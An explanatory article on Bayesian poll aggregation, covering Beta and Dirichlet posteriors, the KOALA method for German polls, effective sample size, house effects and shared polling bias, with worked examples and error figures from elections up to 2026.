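# Bayesian poll aggregation: estimating vote and seat shares from several surveys and reporting the result

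## What a poll measures and how Bayes' rule uses it

Bayesian poll aggregation is a family of statistical methods for estimating an election result from several opinion polls. The analyst starts with a probability distribution over the possible results, calculates how probable the published polls would be under each one, and combines the two using Bayes' rule. This produces a second probability distribution, from which the analyst can take a best estimate, a range of plausible results or the probability that one party is ahead. Websites have averaged polls since the early 2000s, and some publish only a running mean of recent surveys, with no measure of uncertainty. Bayesian methods provide one, but its reliability depends on the assumptions about how polls go wrong.

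A party's vote share is the fraction of all valid votes that it wins, and its seat share is the fraction of seats that it wins in the elected body. In single-member plurality districts, the candidate with the most votes takes the seat and votes for the other candidates elect nobody. As a result, the party with the most votes nationwide tends to win a larger share of seats than of votes (Lijphart 2012). The gap can be very wide. In the British general election of July 2024, Labour won 33.7% of valid votes (9.7 million of 28.8 million) and 63% of seats (411 of 650), according to the UK Parliament's *Results for a UK general election on 4 July 2024 Great Britain*. Proportional representation aims to give each party a seat share close to its vote share.

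Polls give direct evidence only about votes, not seats. They are used to estimate latent support, which is the true share of voters who favour a party on a given day. Nobody observes this share, so a pollster estimates it by asking a sample of those voters, often about a thousand.

### Sampling error and the margin of error

A different thousand would give a slightly different answer, by the luck of the draw. The Pew Research Center, in *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024), likens this to the way a hand of cards varies from one deal to the next. The name for it is sampling error, and the margin of error that pollsters print beside their results is a measure of it:

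margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the party's share in the poll and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. The factor 1.96 comes from the normal (bell-shaped) curve, which describes chance deviations well in large samples. The curve has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. For a party at 53% in a poll of 1,000, the standard error is √(0.53 × 0.47 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, and the margin of error is 3.1 points. If the pollster repeated the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within that distance of latent support.

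A poll's margin of error applies to each party's share, but readers often apply it to the lead. When two parties split nearly all the vote, a sample that overstates one party's share understates the other's by about the same amount, so the margin on the lead is about twice as large. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives the example of a Republican 5 points ahead in a poll with a 3-point margin on each share. Even if sampling is the only source of error, that poll is compatible with anything from a 1-point deficit to an 11-point lead.

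Because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, halving it takes four times as many respondents. In *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, Simon Jackman (2005) calculated that two polls would each need about 65,000 respondents to have a 95% chance of detecting a true one-point change between them. Most media polls have between 1,000 and 1,500. But the five organisations whose polls Jackman collected for the 2004 Australian election together conducted more than 72,000 interviews in under four months, which is the basic case for combining polls.

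### Bayes' rule

Write θ for latent support and y for the result of a poll. Bayes' rule is then

P(θ | y) = P(θ) × P(y | θ) / P(y)

where the vertical bar means "given". P(θ) is the prior, the probability distribution over θ that the analyst assumes before using the polls. P(y | θ) is the likelihood: the probability of the observed poll for each possible value of θ, under a stated model of how polls err. The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over θ after the analyst has taken the poll into account. The denominator P(y) is the same for every θ and only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. In words, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. A value of θ gains probability if the poll was more to be expected under that value than under the alternatives.

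The poll is fixed and θ varies, so the likelihoods of different values of θ need not add up to one, and only comparisons between them matter. The textbook Bayes Rules! develops this point at some length in its chapter *Bayes' Rule*. Suppose that two parties compete and 530 of 1,000 respondents choose party A. If A's true support were 53%, exactly this count would occur in about 2.5% of random samples. If it were 50%, the figure would be about 0.4%. Both probabilities are small, as they would be for any exact count in a large poll, but the first is six times the second. At a true support of 60%, the likelihood is more than 20,000 times smaller than at 53%, which for practical purposes rules out that value.

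For the prior, a convenient choice is the Beta distribution, a curve over shares between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its height at θ is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1) and its mean is α/(α + β); the larger the sum α + β, the narrower the curve. An analyst who expects a close contest might choose Beta(50, 50), which has its centre at 50% and about 95% of its probability between 40% and 60%. The likelihood of 530 respondents for A and 470 against is proportional to θ^530 × (1 − θ)^470. Multiplying prior by likelihood just adds the exponents:

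θ^49 (1 − θ)^49 × θ^530 (1 − θ)^470 = θ^579 (1 − θ)^519

This is the shape of another Beta distribution, Beta(580, 520). In general, a Beta(α, β) prior and a poll with y supporters among n respondents give the posterior Beta(α + y, β + n − y), as Bayes Rules! shows in *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*.

So the prior has had exactly the effect of 100 extra respondents, 50 on each side. The posterior mean is 580/1,100, or 52.7%, and one can also write it as a weighted average of the prior mean and the poll, with weights of 100 and 1,000:

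(100/1,100) × 50% + (1,000/1,100) × 53% = 52.7%

The posterior has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which gives an approximate 95% interval from 49.8% to 55.7%. The probability that A leads is the share of the posterior above 50%, which is about 96%.

That last number has no counterpart in the margin of error. The classical treatment takes θ as fixed and the sample as random, so "95%" describes how often intervals computed this way would contain θ over many repetitions of the survey. As Rafalab's textbook chapter *Bayesian statistics* explains, it then makes no sense to speak of the probability that θ exceeds one half, because it either does or does not. A Bayesian treats θ as uncertain and can state that probability directly, but has to choose a prior. The prior makes little difference here. A flat prior, which makes every value of θ equally probable, would have given a mean of 53.0%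 and a probability of a lead of about 97%.

### Adding a second poll

To add a second poll, the analyst uses the posterior from the first poll as the prior and applies Bayes' rule again. The order in which the polls arrive does not affect the final posterior. *Bayes Rules!* gives a short proof in "Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses".

A normal curve describes each poll well enough when samples are of ordinary size, which makes the arithmetic even simpler. Jackman supposes that two Australian companies poll at about the same time. Both estimate the two-party-preferred share of the conservative alliance, the Coalition. This share includes votes for smaller parties that go to the Coalition, rather than the other main side, on voters' later preferences. Company A finds 53% among 1,400 respondents and company B finds 50% among 2,500. Each poll's variance is p(1 − p)/n, the square of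 its standard error. A poll's precision is one divided by its variance, and the combined estimate is the average of the two polls, weighted by precision.

| | Coalition share | Respondents | Precision | Weight | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll A | 53% | 1,400 | 5,620 | 36% | 50.4% to 55.6% |
| Poll B | 50% | 2,500 | 10,000 | 64% | 48.0% to 52.0% |
| Combined | 51.1% | 3,900 | 15,620 | 100% | 49.5% to 52.6% |

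The combined share is (5,620 × 53% + 10,000 × 50%) / 15,620 = 51.1%, a little closer to B than the plain average of 51.5%. Precisions add, so the combined curve is narrower than either of the original two. Its standard deviation is √(1/15,620), or 0.8 points.

This average is Bayes' rule again, with poll A as the prior and poll B supplying the likelihood. An analyst who has a separate prior, such as a normal curve based on past elections, can include it in the same average, weighted by its precision. A vague prior has low precision and hardly changes the result.

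More data can lower the probability that the leader is ahead. With poll A alone and a flat prior, the probability that the Coalition was ahead would be about 99%. With both polls it is about 91%, because B's even split pulls the centre of the curve towards 50%, and the extra precision only partly offsets that shift.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

Both worked examples rest on assumptions that real polls often break:

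- The respondents are a simple random sample of the people who will vote. In practice some groups answer surveys more readily than others, and pollsters compensate by weighting, which means counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. Weighting makes the true margin of error larger than the formula gives. Pollsters must also guess who will turn out, and roughly a third of eligible Americans do not vote in presidential elections, according to the Pew Research Center.
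- No poll is biased. Real polling companies have house effects, lasting tendencies to report a party higher or lower than other companies do, and there is also shared bias, an error in the same direction in most or all polls of one election.
- Opinion stands still between one poll and the next. Jackman estimated that the Coalition gained about 2 points over the 2004 campaign, which is more than the margin of error of his combined example.
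- Votes are all that anyone wants to know about. A 91% probability of leading in votes is not a 91% probability of winning a majority of seats.

The assumption of no bias is probably the most harmful, because the harm grows as polls are added. Jackman warns that if two polls err in the same direction, combining them only makes the analyst more confident in a wrong number. His two polls are hypothetical, but poll B has the same figures as the last survey that the company Newspoll published before the 2004 election (50% among 2,500 respondents). The Coalition won 52.7%, just above the combined interval.

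The same is true in the United States. Morris's *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compared 10,443 American general-election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results. Sampling error alone should put about 5% of polls outside their theoretical margin of error on the lead, but about 23% fell outside it.

The effect on a posterior can be drastic. Rafalab applies the normal version of Bayes' rule to the national polls of 2016, using a prior for Hillary Clinton's lead over Donald Trump with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The resulting 95% interval for her lead in the popular vote is 1.6 to 4.0 points, and her probability of winning that vote rounds to 100%. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave her 81.4%. Clinton won the popular vote, so the outcome cannot show that the model's figure was too high, but Rafalab considers it overconfident and attributes the difference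 to a source of uncertainty that the simple model leaves out.

### Nowcast and forecast

A posterior also refers to a date. A nowcast estimates the result if people voted today, and a forecast estimates the result on election day. Most pollsters ask how people would vote "if the election were held today", as the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) notes in *Polling Accuracy*, and some voters decide only in the last days of the campaign or at the polling station. Courtney Kennedy, who directs survey methods at Pew, told journalists in *A Polling Primer* (2024) that most public pollsters are trying to understand the campaign and the mood of voters, not to forecast. Aggregators can also report only a nowcast. *KOALA* (Bauer, Bender and colleagues, 2018) computes the probability that German parties would together win a majority of seats, and calls its figures nowcasts because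 they make no allowance for shifts before election day.

The 96% for party A was also a nowcast. It is the probability that A leads now, though newspapers could easily misreport it as the probability that A will win. A forecast also needs a model of how far opinion may still move. Suppose support could drift in either direction before election day, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The total standard deviation then rises from 1.5 points to about 3.4, the centre stays at 52.7%, and the probability that A finishes ahead falls to about 79%.

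## The likelihood of several polls when only sampling error counts

Most elections have more than two parties, and their shares have to add up to 100%. The multinomial distribution describes a random sample in that case. Let θ₁, …, θₖ be the latent support of k parties, with "others" counted as a party. The probability that n randomly chosen respondents include exactly x₁ supporters of the first party, x₂ of the second and so on is

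P(x | θ) = n! / (x₁! × … × xₖ!) × θ₁^x₁ × … × θₖ^xₖ

The factorials count the orders in which the answers could have come in. They do not involve θ, so they cancel when the analyst normalizes the posterior.

The matching prior is the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. It has one positive parameter α for each party, and with two parties it is the Beta distribution again. Its density is proportional to θ₁^(α₁−1) × … × θₖ^(αₖ−1). As in the two-party case, the exponents add:

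P(θ | x) ∝ θ₁^(x₁+α₁−1) × … × θₖ^(xₖ+αₖ−1)

The posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters x₁ + α₁, …, xₖ + αₖ, written Dirichlet(x + α). A prior is called conjugate when the posterior belongs to the same family. Luque and Sosa (2023), in *Bayesian Analysis for Social Science Research*, recommend conjugate priors for their simplicity, but warn that some states of knowledge are hard to express in this form.

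The posterior mean for party j is (xⱼ + αⱼ) / (n + α₁ + … + αₖ). So αⱼ is a number of imaginary respondents who support party j, like the 50 on each side in the two-party example, though it need not be a whole number. The sum of the α's is the weight of the prior in respondents. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (Rosenman and Liang, 2026) cites a rule of thumb that this sum should not exceed 15% of the poll's sample size. This is easy to satisfy with eight parties, but harder with the ranked ballots the paper studies, because every possible ranking of the candidates is a separate category. The New York Democratic mayoral primary of 2021 allowed 173,485 rankings. One imaginary respondent for each would outnumber the 1,354 real respondents in the paper's example poll by 128 to one.

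### The Forsa poll of September 2013

The polling company Forsa published the last poll before the 2013 German federal election, with 1,995 respondents. Bauer and colleagues use it as the main example of their KOALA method. The conservative Union and the liberal FDP were governing in coalition, and in the poll the FDP stood at exactly 5%, the electoral threshold that a party must reach to receive seats.

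KOALA sets α = 1/2 for every party. Forsa reported eight categories, so the prior is worth four imaginary respondents and the posterior parameters add up to 1,999. Forsa published percentages and not counts, so the count for each party is its percentage times 1,995. The method does not need whole people. Each party's share, taken alone, has a Beta distribution, which gives these intervals:

| | Published share | x + ½ | 95% interval |
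|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 40% | 798.50 | 37.8% to 42.1% |
| SPD | 26% | 519.20 | 24.1% to 27.9% |
| Greens | 10% | 200.00 | 8.7% to 11.4% |
| The Left | 9% | 180.05 | 7.8% to 10.3% |
| FDP | 5% | 100.25 | 4.1% to 6.0% |
| AfD | 4% | 80.30 | 3.2% to 4.9% |

The Pirates (2%) and "others" (4%) make up the rest. The FDP's interval reaches slightly further above 5% than below it, because a share near zero has more room above it than below.

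The choice of α hardly matters with this many respondents. *Exceedance Probabilities for the Dirichlet Distribution* (2016) applies the same model to German polls from 2005 and 2013 with a flat prior (α = 1). Using that prior here would move the FDP's posterior mean from 5.02% to 5.03%.

Merging parties only requires adding their parameters. The Union's and the FDP's parameters sum to 898.75 out of a total of 1,999, so their combined vote share has a mean of 45.0% and a 95% interval from 42.8% to 47.1%.

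The margin on a lead again depends on the correlation between the two shares. In this posterior the correlation between the Union's share and the SPD's is −0.48, so the Union's lead of 14 points has a margin of 3.5 points. Treating the two shares as independent would give a margin of 2.9 points.

KOALA uses simulation for anything more complicated. A draw is one complete set of party shares taken at random from the posterior, and the probability of an event is the fraction of draws in which it happens. Bauer and colleagues take 10,000 draws. The FDP reaches 5% in about half of them, and converting the same draws into seats gives the chances of a coalition majority. Simulation adds its own error, equal to the standard deviation of the simulated quantity divided by the square root of the number of draws. For a probability near 50% and 10,000 draws, this error is half a percentage point.

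### Rounded figures

Forsa's 5% could have been anything from 4.5% to 5.5% before rounding, a substantial range for a party on the threshold. To account for this, KOALA adds a uniform random number between −0.5 and +0.5 points to each published share. It then rescales the shares to 100% and takes one draw from the resulting posterior. It repeats these steps with new random numbers for every draw.

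I calculate from the formula that the correction widens the FDP's 95% interval from 1.9 to about 2.2 points, and the Union's only from 4.3 to 4.5. For a single party with a flat prior, using uniform noise follows from Bayes' rule, because all counts are then equally probable in advance.

The team's software instead adds the noise to the draws, not to the published shares, and only if the user asks for it (Bender and Bauer, 2026, *Package {coalitions}*).

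### Pooling several polls

If several companies poll independently at about the same time, their counts can be added, because multinomial samples with the same latent support combine into one larger multinomial sample. The posterior is then Dirichlet(x + α), where x is the vector of summed counts. KOALA pools the polls published in the last 14 days and uses only the newest from each company, so a company that publishes every week does not count twice. Where polls are rare, as in state elections, Bauer and colleagues suggest also including polls that are 15 to 28 days old, at half their sample size.

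Pooling polls within the window assumes that support barely moves during that time. In the team's German method note, *Koalitionsanalyse KOALA*, Bender, Bauer and colleagues (2017) advise against pooling when an event has clearly shifted opinion between the polls.

The assumption that polls are independent is harder to justify. The team found that results from different German polling companies were too similar to have come from independent samples, so it replaced the total number of respondents with an effective sample size, which is the size of the simple random sample that would give as much information as the polls.

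Suppose that polls A and B have n_A and n_B respondents and that the correlation between their results is ρ. For a party with latent support p, the summed count has the variance

p(1 − p) × [n_A + n_B + 2ρ√(n_A × n_B)]

Dividing the count by n_A + n_B gives the pooled share, and divides the variance by (n_A + n_B)². A simple random sample of m people would have the variance p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal removes p and leaves

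m = (n_A + n_B)² / [n_A + n_B + 2ρ√(n_A × n_B)]

KOALA assumes ρ = 0.5. For polls of 1,500 and 2,000 people, the effective sample size is then

3,500² / (1,500 + 2,000 + √(1,500 × 2,000)) = 12,250,000 / 5,232 = 2,341

For a party at 40%, the margin of error is 2.0 points with 2,341 respondents and 1.6 with 3,500. The larger poll alone would have a margin of 2.1 points, so the second poll adds very little precision.

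Bender and colleagues correctly describe the intended quantity in words, as the sample size at which the binomial variance matches that of the pooled polls, but the formula printed in the KOALA paper is imprecise. It divides the variance of the pooled sample by the variance of a sample of one person. With the variances of counts that the paper defines, this gives 5,232, which is more people than the two companies interviewed. The paper's worked figure of 2,341 is correct.

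A fixed correlation of 0.5 has odd consequences. Seven polls of 2,000 people count as 3,500 respondents, and no number of such polls can count as more than 4,000. Adding a poll of 500 to a poll of 3,000 reduces the effective sample size to 2,593, so the analyst would do better to leave out the small poll. The 2026 version of the software still uses 0.5 as the default.

### Less information or less noise?

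The figure of 0.5 comes from a comparison of two companies, Emnid and Forsa, which published regularly and often interviewed in the same period. The team started from an identity:

Cov(A, B) = ½ × [Var(A) + Var(B) − Var(A − B)]

It estimated the last term from the observed differences between the companies' results. For Var(A) and Var(B) it used the theoretical variances of simple random samples. With equal sample sizes and a theoretical variance V for each poll, the correlation becomes

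ρ = 1 − Var(A − B) / 2V

For the Union, 20 polls from each company gave a correlation of about 0.7, which means the variance of the differences was only about 30% of that expected from independent samples. For a party at 40% in two independent samples of 2,000, the difference should have a standard deviation of 1.5 points; a correlation of 0.7 reduces this to 0.8 points. Bender and colleagues add that the value did not hold for all parties and periods, and that they chose 0.5 as a general figure. Twenty pairs are also too few for a precise estimate. If the differences are normally distributed and independent over time, a 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.8.

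The bigger problem is that the calculation cannot detect an error that both companies share, however large. Suppose that Emnid and Forsa both overstate the Union by 3 points one week and understate it by 3 points the next, on top of ordinary sampling error. Their errors are then strongly correlated, but the common part cancels out of every difference, so Var(A − B) equals 2V and the formula returns a correlation of zero. The formula detects only whether two companies disagree less than simple random samples would.

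There are at least two possible explanations for that. The companies' sampling errors may be correlated, for instance because pollsters adjust their figures towards one another (herding), in which case the second poll adds less information. Or each company's results may vary less than the formula assumes, with errors that are still independent. The values of Var(A) and Var(B) in the identity are then too large, and the correlation is an artefact. For the same closeness between the results, polls of 1,500 and 2,000 people together count as 2,341 respondents under the first explanation and about 6,900 under the second.

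### What weighting does to the variance

Weighting can produce exactly this kind of closeness. Wang (2024), in *Herding, or judgment?*, gives an example with three groups of American voters: 45% lean Democratic, 10% are independent and 45% lean Republican. They vote for the Democrat with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A simple random sample will contain too many Democrats or too many Republicans by chance, and most of its sampling error comes from there. A pollster who knows the true group sizes can weight the sample to match them, which leaves only the variation within groups:

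0.45 × 0.09 + 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.106

Without weighting, the corresponding figure is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Weighting therefore reduces the variance to 42% of its unweighted value, so 1,000 weighted respondents give the same precision as about 2,360 unweighted ones.

Weighting can increase or reduce the margin of error, depending on what the weighting variables predict. The usual advice that weighting increases it rests on Leslie Kish's formula, which multiplies the variance by a design effect of 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, show that this advice holds when the variables predict who responds but not what they answer. Weighting then increases the variance without reducing bias. If the variables predict the answers, weighting tends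 to reduce the variance, and if they predict both, it tends to reduce bias as well. In some of their simulations, which used response rates of 52% and 70%, the weighted mean was more precise than the unweighted mean even though response was almost unrelated to the weighting variable.

Past vote and party allegiance strongly predict the next vote, so less noise is a plausible explanation for the German result. Bauer and colleagues note that the German companies do not fully disclose how they weight, so the published figures are not enough to confirm this. Less noise also does not mean less error. If Wang's pollster wrongly assumes 47% Democratic and 43% Republican leaners, the estimate is 1.6 points too high however many people answer, and every company that uses the same targets makes the same mistake. KOALA's discount is therefore best read as a precaution. It widens the posterior, which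 is probably the right direction, but we cannot determine from the Emnid and Forsa data how much wider it should be.

### Checking the sample size, and the normal shortcut

An aggregator rarely has the individual weights, but a published margin of error sometimes contains a trace of them. The R package *agregR*, which aggregates polls of Brazilian presidential elections, makes use of this. It works out the sample size that the margin implies, compares it with the reported one and keeps the more cautious figure. For a 95% margin calculated at a share of 50%, the implied size is

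n = 0.25 × (1.96 / margin)²

In Rosenman and Liang's survey of New York primary polls, a 2021 Ipsos poll reported 906 respondents and a margin of error of 5.7 points, which implies an effective sample size of only 296. The rule would use 296, which triples the variance compared with using 906. An Emerson poll reported 1,284 respondents and a margin of 2.7 points, which implies about 1,317, so the rule would keep the reported 1,284.

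The check works only if the margin includes the design effect, as it did in just five of the 14 polls in that survey. For the rest, the implied number is mostly the same as the reported one. When the design effect is included, it usually comes from Kish's formula, which overstates the variance if the weights predict the vote. The rule therefore protects against pollsters who claim too much precision, but it sometimes discards real precision.

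*agregR* also replaces the multinomial likelihood with a normal distribution for each candidate, calculating the sampling variance from the usual formula with the cautious figure as the sample size. Its documentation reports nearly identical results to a full multinomial model for the leading candidates, with much faster computation. The intervals are also close for the FDP in the Forsa poll: 4.0% to 6.0% from the normal distribution and 4.1% to 6.0% from the Dirichlet posterior.

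The normal approximation works less well for very small parties. If 5 of 500 respondents name a party, the normal interval runs from 0.1% to 1.9%, while the Dirichlet posterior with α = 1/2 gives 0.4% to 2.2%. With slightly fewer supporters, the normal interval would include negative shares. Separate normal curves for each party also ignore the correlation between parties, so they are a poor basis for the margin of error on a lead. Their great advantage is that other errors are easy to add, because a house effect shifts the centre of the curve and any further source of error adds to its variance.

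## Errors that polls share, and why more polls help less and less

With a normal likelihood, an analyst can write the two kinds of bias that sampling theory ignores as extra terms. Suppose that company j publishes poll i when latent support is θ. The result is

yᵢ = θ + b + hⱼ + eᵢ

where eᵢ is the chance error of that poll, hⱼ is the company's house effect and b is the shared bias. A house effect is relative to other companies, so house effects average zero across the companies. The shared bias is the distance between the average company and the truth. If the average company reports a party 2 points too low and company j reports it 3 points too low, then b = −2 and hⱼ = −1. Some authors use "house effect" for the sum of the two, which is the company's total bias.

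House effects come from choices that a company makes once and then keeps. Jackman lists the mode of interview (telephone, face to face or online), sampling and weighting, the wording and order of questions, and the day and hour of the call. In the 66 polls he collected between June and October 2004, the Coalition's share ranged from 42% to 54%, more widely than in its actual results across 22 elections over half a century. Differences between companies accounted for 41% of the variation among the polls.

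Polls share a bias when polling companies make the same choice or face the same obstacle. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) gives several examples. All telephone polls miss people without a telephone. Most companies use similar rules to guess who will vote, so a surprise in turnout affects them all. Supporters of the trailing candidate are also less likely to answer surveys, and most companies do not correct for this.

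### Why polls cannot reveal their shared bias

House effects show up as differences between companies' results, but a bias shared by all the polls can't be detected from the polls alone. Adding 3 points to true support θ and subtracting 3 points from the shared bias b leaves every poll's expected result, and therefore the likelihood, unchanged. If the polls average 50%, they fit equally well with true support of 50% and no bias, 53% and a bias of −3 points, or 47% and a bias of +3 points. The same holds when support changes during the campaign, because the analyst can add the same constant to every day's support and subtract it from b.

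Statisticians say that θ and b are not separately identified. More polls make the estimate of θ + b more precise but give no information about how to divide the sum between θ and b, so that information has to come from outside the polls.

The election result is one outside source. Jackman's model allows support to drift from day to day but fixes its final value at the 52.74% that the Coalition won. The model then estimates each company's total bias from the gap between its polls and that path. The last column of the table subtracts the five-company average bias from each company's total, which leaves the house effect in the narrow sense.

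| | Mode | Total bias (points) | 95% interval | House effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANU/ninemsn | Online | −5.7 | −7.3 to −4.2 | −2.9 |
| Roy Morgan | Mostly face to face | −4.9 | −6.6 to −3.2 | −2.1 |
| Newspoll | Telephone | −2.9 | −4.6 to −1.2 | −0.1 |
| ACNielsen | Telephone | −1.1 | −2.8 to 0.6 | +1.7 |
| Galaxy | Telephone | +0.1 | −2.0 to 1.8 | +2.9 |
| Average | | −2.8 | −4.3 to −1.2 | 0 |

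The online poll, whose respondents selected themselves, had the largest bias. Jackman warns against attributing this bias to the internet itself, because the effect of polling online cannot be separated from the effect of self-selection.

This method needs the result, so it works only after the election. During the campaign, many models instead force the house effects to have a mean or median of zero, and leave b out. This treats the average or median company as unbiased. Jackman did this in a version of the paper written before the election, but later concluded that the data did not support the assumption. With an average bias of −2.8 points, the constraint would have put the Coalition at about 49.9% on election day instead of 52.7%. Newspoll was the median company, and a median constraint would have given almost the same figure.

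The pooled estimate also depends on which companies are included. The three telephone companies had an average bias of −1.3 points, so using only them would have given about 51.4%. Galaxy, the most accurate company, had a house effect as large as the online poll's, so an analyst who looked only at how much the companies disagreed would have had no reason to trust either one more than the other.

A zero-average constraint is still useful for separating companies from one another, and it keeps the estimate from jumping whenever a company with a large house effect publishes a poll. But the model should also include a separate term for the shared bias, b. The third solution is to put a prior on b, for example a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. If the prior on θ is flat, the polls don't change the prior on b. The posterior for θ is then centred on the poll average,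 and its variance is τ² plus the variance that remains in that average. The prior on b therefore doesn't move the estimate, but it stops the posterior from becoming narrower than the analyst's uncertainty about the polling industry as a whole.

Modellers can easily set such a prior by accident. Jackman gives each company's total bias an independent normal prior with mean zero and a standard deviation of 7.5 points. This is harmless in his model because it uses the election result to estimate the biases. Without the result, the same priors would imply that the average bias has a standard deviation of 7.5/√5, or 3.4 points, for five companies and 1.7 points for 20. Independent priors therefore imply that the shared bias shrinks as the number of companies grows, however much their methods have in common.

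### How large the shared bias has been

The width of the prior on b has to come from past elections. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 US state-level races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. The root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) in the Republican share of the two-party vote was about 3.5 points, about twice what most published margins of error imply. It was 3.7 points for Senate polls, 3.9 for governors and 2.5 for presidential polls, whereas simple random samples would have given 2.0 or 2.1.

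Across all these elections the errors centred on zero, so the polls did not consistently favour either party. The errors could be only noise in individual polls, or each election could have its own bias, with the biases cancelling over the years. Averaging the polls within each race helps distinguish the two, because it should remove most of the noise. The averages still missed the results by more than averages of simulated polls with twice the theoretical variance.

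The team then fitted a hierarchical model that gives each race its own bias and its own excess variance. The biases come from a common distribution, whose width the model estimates from all the races. The average absolute bias was 2.1 points for Senate races, 2.3 for governors and 1.2 for presidential races. When the team applied the model to simulated polls without any bias, it estimated an average absolute bias of about 0.2 points, so the method creates little of the effect. The estimates showed no clear trend over time, even though response rates fell from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012.

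Polls of different races in the same state also share some bias. The correlation between the biases for two offices was between 0.39 and 0.50. A model that covers several races therefore needs a shared bias term as well as one for each race.

The factor of two summarizes these polls and is not a general rule for correcting margins of error. Bias does not shrink as the sample grows, so doubling the margin of a very large online poll could still leave it far too small. A reader made this objection in a discussion of the blog post *Survey Statistics* (2026), and one of the study's authors agreed.

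Tierney and Volfovsky (2024), in *Bias and excess variance in election polling*, object that the original model lets the gap between polls and result change only in a straight line over time. If opinion moves in any other way, the model counts some of the movement as polling error. Their alternative lets support vary freely over time and gives less weight to early polls when opinion is volatile. They conclude that earlier estimates of bias were too extreme by about 10% for presidential races and 25% for Senate races. A rough correction would reduce the Senate figure from 2.1 to about 1.7 points, which is still close to the sampling error of a single poll.

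Their model is also less sensitive than the original to the choice of polls. When they varied how many days of polling to include, the estimate of which candidate the polls had overstated changed in 17% of presidential contests under their model, compared with 30% under the original.

*Bias and Variance in Multiparty Election Polls* (Selb, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for Germany. It adapts the hierarchical model to several parties and applies it to 5,240 national polls from 1994 to 2021. On election day the average absolute bias was about 1.5 points per party. The Christian Democrats had the largest, at 3.2 points, and the Greens the smallest, at 0.9. The variance was about twice what the usual margins of error imply. The paper finds little evidence of house effects and attributes the shared biases to similar methodological problems across the industry.

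The Christian Democrats are the party called the Union in the Forsa example. The German polling companies therefore made their largest errors on a party where Emnid and Forsa agreed closely.

### From 2024 to 2026

Recent American studies usually report errors on the lead, so the figures below need halving to be comparable with the vote-share errors above.

AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) analysed 611 poll results from the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign. These polls missed the lead by 3.3 points on average, down from 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. The report gives both an absolute error, which ignores direction, and a signed error, in which misses in opposite directions cancel. Comparing the two indicates how much of the error the polls shared. The table shows both for national presidential polls. A positive signed error means that the polls overstated the Democrat.

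| | Absolute error on the lead | Signed error on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.9 | −3.3 |
| 2004 | 2.3 | +1.4 |
| 2008 | 2.2 | −0.1 |
| 2012 | 3.1 | −3.0 |
| 2016 | 2.1 | +1.0 |
| 2020 | 4.1 | +3.7 |
| 2024 | 2.6 | +2.5 |

Individual polls were about as accurate in 2008 as in 2024, but averaging them helped much more in 2008, when the misses cancelled almost completely. In 2024 nearly all the misses were in the same direction, so the average of 60 poll results was hardly more accurate than a typical single result. The root mean square of the seven signed errors is 2.5 points on the lead, or about 1.2 points on a party's share.

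Polls broke their recent pattern in the 2026 midterm elections by underestimating Democrats. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, reports that House polls in the last three weeks had Democrats about 9 points ahead nationally, while the count suggested they would win by about 14. That is an error of about 5 points on the lead, or 2.5 points on the share. Across individual races and the national vote, Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points on the lead, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998, and they beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, found that RealClearPolling's averages had the wrong leader in the Texas governor's race and the South Carolina Senate race.

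Morris attributes most of the error to the models that pollsters used to decide who would vote. In his own September and October polls, respondents who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the result. This suggests that the pollsters reached the right people but weighted them wrongly, although he notes that the comparison cannot rule out every kind of non-response. The evidence comes from one polling operation, but a turnout model shared by many companies would shift their results in the same direction.

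The 2026 result is a problem for anyone who wants to correct polls using the last known bias. Jackman proposed carrying his bias estimates over to the next campaign. This makes sense for the differences between companies if their methods stay the same, but it is much riskier for the bias they share. The 2024 polls overstated Democratic leads by 2.7 points on average. Subtracting that from the 9-point lead in the 2026 polls would have given about 6 points and increased the error from 5 points to nearly 8.

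Basing τ on a few recent elections is also risky. The average signed error on the lead was only +0.1 points in the 2018 midterms and −0.6 in the 2022 midterms. A prior based on them would have made the 2026 error look practically impossible. Political Wire's *Are Midterm Polls Underestimating Republicans?* (2026) quotes *Washington Post* figures for 14 election cycles, in which the one-sided error averaged 2 points and reached 4.7 in the worst year. Even 14 cycles are a small sample for estimating how often large errors occur, so a cautious analyst would choose a prior with a wide spread or heavy tails.

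### The error of an average

Suppose that every poll in an election has the same bias, whose root mean square size over many elections is b, and an independent error with standard deviation s. (Here b stands for a typical size, where above it was the bias in one election.) Averaging m polls leaves the bias as it is and divides the variance of the independent error by m. The two parts are unrelated, so their squares add:

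error of the average = √(b² + s²/m)

The American figures give plausible values. If biases follow a normal curve, an average absolute bias of 2 points corresponds to a root mean square of about 2.5. For the total error of one poll to be 3.5 points, s must then be √(3.5² − 2.5²), or about 2.45. These values are illustrative, since the true ones differ between offices and countries.

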